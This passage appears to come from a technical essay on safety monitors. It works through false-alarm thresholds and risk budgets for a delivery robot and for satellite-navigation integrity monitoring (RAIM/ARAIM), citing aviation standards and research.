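| C_H/C_F | Best δ, harmless fallback | Best δ, f_false = 0.001 | Best δ, f_false = 0.01 |
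|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

A team that cares more about safety should accept more false alarms if the fallback is harmless. But if the fallback causes harm once in a hundred uses, false alarms also hurt people, so the best δ never exceeds 0.008, however much the team cares about safety. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.008 would then reduce the bound on harm from 0.00156 to 0.00129.

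Alarm fatigue shifts the threshold in the same direction. At δ = 0.08, about 89% of the robot's alarms would be false, almost exactly the share Drew and colleagues found in intensive care. Suppose the remote operator's response time rises steadily from 2.8 minutes with no false alarms to 8.5 minutes at δ = 0.08. This slowdown affects the threshold as much as an f_false of about 0.004 would, lowering the best δ at a ratio of 1,000 from 0.08 to 0.015. The slope is invented, but a team could measure it for its own operators.

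### Fewer false alarms without more harm

A *graded response* takes a minor precaution when the evidence is weak and uses the full fallback only when the evidence is strong. Suppose the robot slows down when the monitor's wealth reaches 5 and hands over to the fallback at 125. By Ville's inequality, it slows down needlessly in at most 20% of missions and hands over needlessly in at most 0.8%. If driving slowly cuts the hazard rate h to a tenth without weakening the monitor's evidence, misses and late alarms contribute about 0.0007 to the bound, compared with 0.0009 for a single threshold at 125.

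Grading alarms by severity may also protect people's attention. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra hundred alarms an hour was associated with an added delay of less than a second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones. The equipment may explain part of the difference, because only the less severe alarms go silent automatically when the patient's readings return to normal.

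Grading alarms depends on ranking each problem correctly. On the A340, the failure of one fuel computer was a level 1 fault, which produced an amber message but no sound. A low-fuel warning was level 2, with a chime and a warning light. If designers rank a serious problem too low, the effect can be much like a miss.

Requiring a second monitor to confirm the alarm reduces δ but increases the miss probability P(D > d), because either monitor can delay the alarm. If two monitors each have a δ of 0.05 and their false alarms are independent, both raise a false alarm in 0.25% of missions. When both respond to the failure with ε = 0.1, the bracket for misses and delay rises from 0.076 to at most 0.082. A single monitor with the pair's false-alarm probability would have a bracket of 0.100.

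This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the second monitor can detect the failure. If it cannot sense a wet floor, the pair will report one only by coincidence. The A340's rule had a related weakness, because the confirmation it required depended on the faulty definition of a healthy computer.

More informative signals increase ε, which improves both sides of the trade-off. If a new sensor doubles ε to 0.2, the best δ at a ratio of 1,000 falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and the contribution from misses and delay falls from 0.00072 to 0.00024. Drew and colleagues traced many false alarms to heart signals that were weak in some of a patient's electrode readings but clear in others, and they recommend that monitors use all seven available readings. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the A340 should have monitored how fuel was distributed among its tanks. An uneven distribution would have shown up much earlier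 in the flight than an almost empty tank, and checking for it seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

Sometimes it is enough to use existing signals better. In the heated building, for example, the best monitor based its bets on similar earlier states. This takes some computing time but requires no new sensor.

A less costly fallback lowers C_F, and a safer one lowers f_false. Suppose that after an alarm the robot stops and asks a remote worker to look through its camera, which costs a tenth as much as abandoning the delivery. If harm used to cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, it now costs 1,000 times as much, and the best δ rises from 0.008 to 0.08. The total cost of false alarms stays the same, while the contribution from misses and delay falls from 0.00091 to 0.00072. But there are ten times as many false alarms, and the remote worker may start approving them without looking.

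### If harm has no price

Letting the robot out means accepting some risk of injury in order to deliver parcels, though many people would object to weighing an injury against late parcels. If no number of deliveries could justify any additional risk of injury, and the fallback is harmless, the best δ is 1 and the robot never leaves its charging station. If the fallback is itself dangerous, there is a best threshold even without comparing injuries with late parcels, because both errors cause the same kind of harm. For f_false = 0.01, that threshold is the 0.008 found above.

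A common alternative is to set a fixed ceiling on the probability of harm and choose the smallest δ that keeps the bound below it. In aviation, the ceiling for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is about one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby derive this figure from a fleet of a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these hundred failures should be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each failure can have a rate of about one in a billion per hour. At exactly that rate, the hundred failures together would still cause one catastrophe per fleet on average, so this ceiling also allows some deaths.

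Suppose the robot's ceiling is 0.001 per mission and its fallback is harmless. The proof terms take 0.0002, which leaves 0.0008 for misses and delay:

$$0.00008\left[1+\ln\frac{250}{\delta}\right] \le 0.0008 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge 250\,e^{-9} \approx 0.031$$

This is the δ we would get from a cost ratio of about 390, so the ceiling implies a cost ratio even if nobody states one. Lowering the ceiling to 0.0009 raises the required δ to 0.11 and the implied ratio to about 1,350. Raising it to 0.0011 lowers δ to 0.009 and the ratio to 110. A 10% change in the ceiling therefore changes the number of false alarms more than threefold, yet hardly anyone could justify choosing 0.001 over 0.0011.

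Still, unlike prices, a ceiling prevents the delivery company from justifying more injuries by placing a higher value on its parcels. This matters because the people in the corridor bear the risk while the company gets most of the benefit. A team can also use both approaches. A ceiling of 0.001 requires a δ of at least 0.031, so a team whose costs point to 0.08 can keep that value, while a team whose costs point to 0.008 has to raise it to 0.031 and accept more false alarms.

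Sometimes no threshold satisfies the ceiling. If the fallback causes harm once in a hundred uses, the lowest bound the robot can reach is 0.00129, so the team would have to improve something other than the threshold. Doubling ε would bring the bound down to 0.0006. A ceiling on harm doesn't limit how often the alarm interrupts the service, so satellite navigation has a separate continuity requirement.

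## A complete risk budget in satellite navigation

Civil aviation regulators set separate numerical limits on how often a satellite receiver may give a dangerously wrong position without warning and how often the service may fail during an approach. These limits cover both kinds of error that a monitor can make. To get a receiver approved, its makers have to show that a sum much like the robot's stays within these limits.

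### What the receiver has to guarantee

A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite by timing a radio signal. It must solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and the error of its clock), so it needs four satellites. With a fifth it can tell that one satellite is faulty, and with a sixth it can tell which one, as Joerger and Pervan (2016) explain in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*.

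This self-check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. It has supported horizontal guidance for hundreds of thousands of aircraft since the mid-1990s, according to Blanch, Walter and Liu in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems*. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) extends the check to several satellite systems at once, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, and could eventually support vertical guidance as well. ICAO's *Amendments to Annex 10* (2025) lists ARAIM among the changes to the international standards.

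*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, illustrates the check with a single unknown. Two instruments measure the same position, each with a standard deviation of 1, and read 0 and 10. The best estimate is the average, 5. The difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √2, so a gap of 10 is about 7 standard deviations. Ordinary errors should almost never produce such a gap, so at least one instrument is probably faulty. If both were wrong by the same amount, their readings would agree and the check would not detect the fault.

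The chapter gives the ICAO limits for an approach called LPV-200, in which satellites guide the aircraft down to about 200 feet.

| Term | Meaning | Limit for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest acceptable position error | 35 m vertically, 40 m horizontally |
| Time to alert | Longest acceptable delay before the crew gets a warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | Probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning comes in time | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
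| Continuity risk | Probability that the service fails unexpectedly during the operation | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

A position error above the alert limit with no timely warning is *hazardously misleading information*, or HMI. The receiver can't measure its own error, so it calculates a *protection level*, a distance that the error has at most the permitted probability of exceeding without an alert. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft can fly the approach.

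### The sum over faults

The calculation starts from a list of hypotheses. Under H₀, all satellites are working normally. Under each of the others, a particular set of satellites is faulty and the rest are fine. Exactly one hypothesis is true at any moment, so the rule of total probability gives

$$P(\text{HMI}) \;\le\; \sum_{k} P(\text{HMI}\mid H_k)\,P(H_k) \;+\; P_{\text{NM}}$$

The sum covers H₀ and the faults the receiver monitors. P_NM is the total probability of the faults it does not monitor, all of which count as HMI. Stanford engineers were already using such a sum in 1998, when Pervan, Pullen and Christie published *A Multiple Hypothesis Approach to Satellite Navigation Integrity*.

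| Satellite navigation | The robot's bound |
|---|---|
| Ordinary errors add up to a dangerous one, $P(\text{HMI}\mid H_0)$ | Residual risk, β |
| A set of satellites is faulty, $P(H_k)$ | Model failure, p, divided by type |
| The fault causes HMI, $P(\text{HMI}\mid H_k)$ | Miss, P(D > d), with d equal to the time to alert |
| Unmonitored faults, $P_{\text{NM}}$ | Failures outside the monitor's guarantee, p_out |

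The risk budget has no separate term for delay. The rules fix the time to alert at 6 seconds, so they count bad guidance as harmless up to that limit and as a miss beyond it. In the notation used for the robot, h is zero for the first 6 seconds.

The sum also has no term for a proof flaw, π. Aviation handles design errors separately, by requiring stricter development methods for functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

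Finally, the sum covers only the risk of misleading information, which doesn't always lead to harm because a crew with a bad position may still notice the problem and recover. But it leaves out anything that goes wrong after an alert, when the pilots have to break off the approach. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) points out that without a limit on false alerts, frequent interruptions could make the system "impractical or even unsafe". The continuity requirement therefore also limits the harm from false alarms, though it doesn't estimate f_false.

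### One approach in numbers

Suppose a receiver uses ten GPS satellites, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ of being faulty at any given moment. We consider only vertical errors, as in the Stanford chapter. For illustration, let the vertical error have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres with all ten satellites and 2.5 metres with any one left out.

The receiver calculates its height from all ten satellites, then ten more times with a different satellite left out each time. It raises an alert if any of these ten heights differs from the main one by more than a threshold T. While everything works, each difference has a standard deviation of

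$$\sqrt{2.5^2 - 1.5^2} = 2 \text{ metres}$$

The false-alert budget determines T. In the chapter's example, the receiver gets half of the continuity limit, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. It makes ten comparisons, each of which can be too high or too low, so there are twenty cases. If each case gets an equal share of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the union bound guarantees that the total probability of a false alert stays within the budget. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.07 standard deviations with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷. The standard deviation is 2 metres, so T is 10.1 metres.

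To bound the integrity risk, suppose satellite 7 is faulty and has pushed the main height 35 metres too high without an alert. Because there was no alert, the height calculated without satellite 7 is within 10.1 metres of the main one, so it must be at least 24.9 metres too high. That height doesn't use the faulty satellite and has only ordinary errors, so an error of 24.9 metres is about ten standard deviations. This argument works however large the fault is.

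Some faults remain unmonitored. Ten satellites form 45 pairs, and the probability that both satellites in a pair are faulty at once is 10⁻¹⁰, for a total of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. A fault across all of GPS could produce signals that agree with one another, and a receiver using only GPS can't detect such a fault. Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity Over Time in Advanced RAIM*, assume that these faults occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour and last an hour on average, so one is present with probability 10⁻⁸. Together, the unmonitored faults use up 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ allowed.

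The protection level, VPL, is the distance at which the rest of the sum uses up the remaining budget:

$$2\,Q\!\left(\frac{\text{VPL}}{1.5}\right) + 10 \times 10^{-5}\; Q\!\left(\frac{\text{VPL}-10.1}{2.5}\right) = 1.855 \times 10^{-7}$$

Here Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is more than z standard deviations above its average. The first term, for ordinary errors, is negligible. One of the ten satellites is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, so the receiver may miss up to 0.19% of these faults. That corresponds to 2.9 standard deviations, and the protection level is 10.1 + 2.9 × 2.5, or 17.4 metres. This is well below 35 metres, so the aircraft can fly the approach.

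As with the robot, making false alerts rarer has only a small drawback. If the false-alert budget were ten times smaller, the threshold would rise to 11.0 metres and the protection level to 18.2 metres.

At the actual alert limit of 35 metres, single faults and ordinary errors contribute almost nothing. Almost all of the remaining risk, 1.45 × 10⁻⁸, comes from faults the receiver doesn't check for. This holds only if large ordinary errors are no more common than a normal curve predicts, out to ten standard deviations, where nobody has enough data to check. The Stanford chapter acknowledges that real errors may not be normally distributed, and assumes that engineers can find a normal curve that bounds them.

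### Where the fault probabilities come from

The figure of 10⁻⁵ comes from a commitment by the operators of GPS, stated in *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a national version of the ICAO standard. In any hour, the probability that a satellite's range error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy bound it broadcasts and no alert reaches the receiver within 10 seconds must be at most 10⁻⁵.

*Bayesian Inference of GNSS Failures* (Milner, Macabiau and Thevenon, 2015) compared this commitment with the record. Earlier research had found 28 potential anomalies in about 2.2 million satellite-hours between 2004 and mid-2012, a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is slightly higher than promised. The list may omit faults shorter than 15 minutes, and nobody had independently confirmed all 28 anomalies.

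Using a prior chosen to carry little information, they calculated with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. For a one-in-a-billion chance of the true rate being higher, the bound was 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. They conclude that designers should multiply the committed rate by two to five.

Some designers have made more cautious assumptions. Designers of the American Local Area Augmentation System (LAAS), which uses ground stations at an airport to check the signals, assumed a rate of 10⁻⁴ per satellite-hour, ten times the committed rate. Designers of systems for the most demanding landings assumed that a threatening disturbance in the ionosphere was always present, which amounts to setting p = 1.

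In our example, multiplying the fault probability by five raises the protection level from 17.4 to 19.2 metres. Multiplying it by ten makes a pair of faults a hundred times as likely. The 45 pairs then contribute 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the whole integrity budget, so the receiver would have to start monitoring pairs.

Designers sometimes start with the risk budget and derive the requirements for each component from it. For landings in very poor visibility, Pervan and colleagues had to keep the integrity risk below 10⁻⁹ with three ground receivers. Their method assumed that two receivers would never fail together, so they required each receiver's failure probability to be at most 10⁻⁵. This is a requirement that the receivers' builders must meet, not an estimate of how often the receivers fail.

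Their results also show that assuming a higher fault probability can raise the protection level only slightly. Raising the assumed probability a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, increased the protection level by only 19%. An uncorrected underestimate is more serious, as it was for the robot's p.

New satellite systems have shorter records. For a system of 24 satellites, a year without faults would support an upper bound on the fault rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ per satellite-hour, at the same one-in-a-billion level of doubt. Lowering that bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would take 30 years. Russia's GLONASS had 192 potential anomalies between 2009 and August 2012, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per satellite-hour, though that count is based on a different definition of an anomaly.

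These estimates, like those of the robot's p, assume that the future will resemble the past. The Stanford chapter argues that records alone can't guarantee low enough probabilities, even if fault rates are constant. It also calls for published commitments from the operators and continued ground monitoring, although it says operators are unlikely to accept liability for breaking those commitments.

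### Testing for rare failures

Before a receiver enters service, its makers must also test whether its software meets the integrity limit. For horizontal ARAIM the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and Blanch and colleagues calculate that a direct test would take more than 300 million simulated hours.

They shorten the test by making faults more common. If ordinary errors contribute almost nothing, all the risk comes from hours with a fault, and the test can leave out the others. With up to 12 GPS and 12 Galileo satellites in use, the probabilities of all the faults add up to at most 1.2 × 10⁻³. Dividing every fault probability by this number keeps the faults in proportion but puts one in practically every trial. The limit rises by the same factor:

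$$\frac{10^{-7}}{1.2 \times 10^{-3}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

The test then takes about 380,000 simulated hours. A receiver that just meets the limit would fail about 32 times on average, and one with twice the permitted risk about 63 times. Setting the threshold at 45 failures keeps the chance of rejecting the first receiver or accepting the second to about 1%.

By the 3/n rule, 36,000 trials without a failure would have been enough to show with 95% confidence that a receiver meets the limit. But a receiver that just meets the limit would average three failures in that many trials and pass only 5% of the time, so the longer test is fairer to manufacturers.

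Small faults do little damage and large ones are easy to detect, so a test that used a single fault size could easily miss the dangerous sizes in between. Blanch and colleagues instead let each fault grow steadily until it would cause an error of 1.5 times the protection level. When several satellites are faulty, they set the relative sizes of the errors to make the fault nearly as hard to detect as possible. They also spread the trials over 40 satellite geometries.

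The same method could work for the robot. With these error rates, a test would need about 315,000 missions to show that undetected failures occur in at most one mission in 10,000. If p is 0.01 and every test mission includes a failure, it would need about 3,150. But the team would have to know which failures occur and in what proportions, and the test can't check that. The test would also have to assume that p is 0.01, just as the receiver test assumes the satellite fault rates.

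### When the receiver drops a satellite

Because an alert interrupts the approach, many receivers first try to identify the faulty satellite and continue without it. Joerger and Pervan show that this *exclusion* reduces the continuity risk but raises the integrity risk, because the receiver may exclude the wrong satellite.

It also makes the risk easy to miscalculate. While the receiver uses all its satellites, its position error is independent of the test for faults, provided ordinary errors are normally distributed. Engineers can then multiply the probability of a large error by the probability that the test misses the fault. After the receiver excludes a satellite, the error and the test are no longer independent, so engineers can't simply multiply the two probabilities.

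Suppose three instruments measure a true height of 100 metres, and ordinary errors make them read 100, 108 and 108. The correct reading looks faulty because it disagrees with the other two, so the receiver drops it and reports their average, 108. Unusually large errors triggered the test, and they are still in that average. A calculation that ignores the test would treat the two remaining readings as ordinary ones and so underestimate the likely error in their average.

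*Risking to underestimate the integrity risk* (Zaminpardaz, Teunissen and Tiberius, 2019) measures the error caused by an approximation that ignores the link between test and estimate. In a toy model with one unknown and no real fault, the approximation made the calculated risk about 300 times too small. In an example with six satellites, a false-alarm probability of 10% and a vertical limit of 15 metres, the true risk was 1.7%, but the approximation gave 0.2%. The paper proves that the approximation always understates the risk in the toy model when there is no fault. It gives no proof for real positioning problems, but its satellite examples followed the same pattern.

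Our LPV-200 calculation avoids the mistake because it never drops a satellite. It also doesn't need independence, since it uses only the fact that two nearby heights can't have very different errors. A robot that responded to an alarm by ignoring the disagreeing sensor and driving on would need the more careful calculation.

### From one moment to a whole flight

A receiver checks its position at one moment, but the rules limit the risk over an hour or a whole approach. Real errors persist for a while but also drift, so each hour contains many partly independent chances of a dangerous error. Early ARAIM designs applied the full risk limit to each moment, which would be right if errors stayed constant throughout the flight, because one check would then cover the whole flight.

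Milner and colleagues (2020) calculate how many independent checks would carry the same risk as a given period of flight. They count an error as dangerous only if it lasts for the whole time to alert, so the number is at most 360 for an hour of cruising flight with 10 seconds to alert, and at most 25 for a 150-second approach with 6 seconds to alert. In simulations of an hour's flight with the standard algorithm, it was about 100. An earlier case study, *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, reported more than 1,700.

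False alerts accumulate in the same way. A threshold of 5.33 standard deviations gives a false-alert probability of 10⁻⁷ for a single check, but about 10⁻⁵ over an hour with realistic errors. Reducing the hourly probability to 10⁻⁷ requires a threshold of 6.15 standard deviations.

The persistence of faults matters too. A GPS fault lasts an hour on average before the operators warn users, so an aircraft may begin its flight with a fault already present. The probability that a given satellite is faulty at some point during a one-hour flight is

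$$10^{-5} \times (1 + 1) = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

The probability has two parts, one for faults already present and one for faults that begin during the flight. Using the hourly rate alone would give half the correct probability.

The Stanford chapter treats the risk at one moment as an adequate stand-in for the risk of a whole approach. Allowing for all 25 checks in our example raises the protection level from 17.4 to 19.6 metres, which is still acceptable. The correction matters more when there are few satellites to spare. In simulations of horizontal ARAIM by Milner and colleagues (2020), with 24 satellites each from GPS and Galileo, it reduced the share of users with adequate service from 98.9% to 96.4%. With 23 each, it reduced the share from 90% to 51%.

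Existing receivers have the same problem. *Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Song, Milner and Macabiau, 2024) examines it for the RAIM that airliners already use and proposes changes to the standard tests.

### Why the same sum is harder for a robot

ARAIM can list its faults because each hypothesis specifies only which satellites are wrong, not why. A clock failure, a damaged antenna and a defect nobody has thought of all belong to the same hypothesis if they occur on satellite 7. For the robot, we listed causes, such as fast trolleys and wet floors, so the list omits any cause we don't know about. The builders of a hand-written model can at least include a hypothesis for each assumption they stated. A learned model of an open environment may be wrong in ways that don't correspond to any stated assumption.

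Even ARAIM's list is incomplete, because it leaves out faults that affect several satellite systems at once, which experts consider too unlikely. But an attacker could imitate all the systems together. If the fake signals agreed with one another, the receiver would find nothing wrong, just as an error shared by both instruments in the Stanford example goes undetected. The satellites' fault records can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is.

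A comparable record for the robot is possible in principle. Collecting 2.2 million hours would take one robot about 255 years, but a thousand robots could do it in about three months. Keeping the system unchanged while the record builds up would be harder. Milner and colleagues (2015) note that even a new generation of satellites may require starting the record again. A fleet that updated its learned model every week would have to start again about a dozen times in those three months. The fleet's hours would also provide little evidence about p_start, because all the robots share one model.

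The receiver also has the satellites' positions, so it can calculate how an error in one signal would change its position estimate. This let us bound the danger from satellite 7 without knowing the size of its fault. Engineers can sometimes do a similar calculation for a hand-built model, as they did for the water tank, but rarely for a learned one. A small change in a camera image may change a neural network's output completely or not at all, so the team would have to rely on tests.

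A fixed time to alert of 6 seconds is practical because the receiver can compare all its signals at once. The robot's statistical monitor needs more than 11 minutes, so the team would have to show that a failed model can't cause harm in that time, or find signals that reveal the failure sooner.

Redundant sensors could provide such signals for some failures. If two cameras and a laser scanner measure the distance to the same shelf, the robot can compare their readings much as a receiver compares satellite measurements. Manufacturers' records might supply the fault rates. The resulting budget would cover faulty distance readings but not wet floors, which don't affect those readings. Wet floors would belong in P_NM, and the team would need another way to estimate how often they occur.
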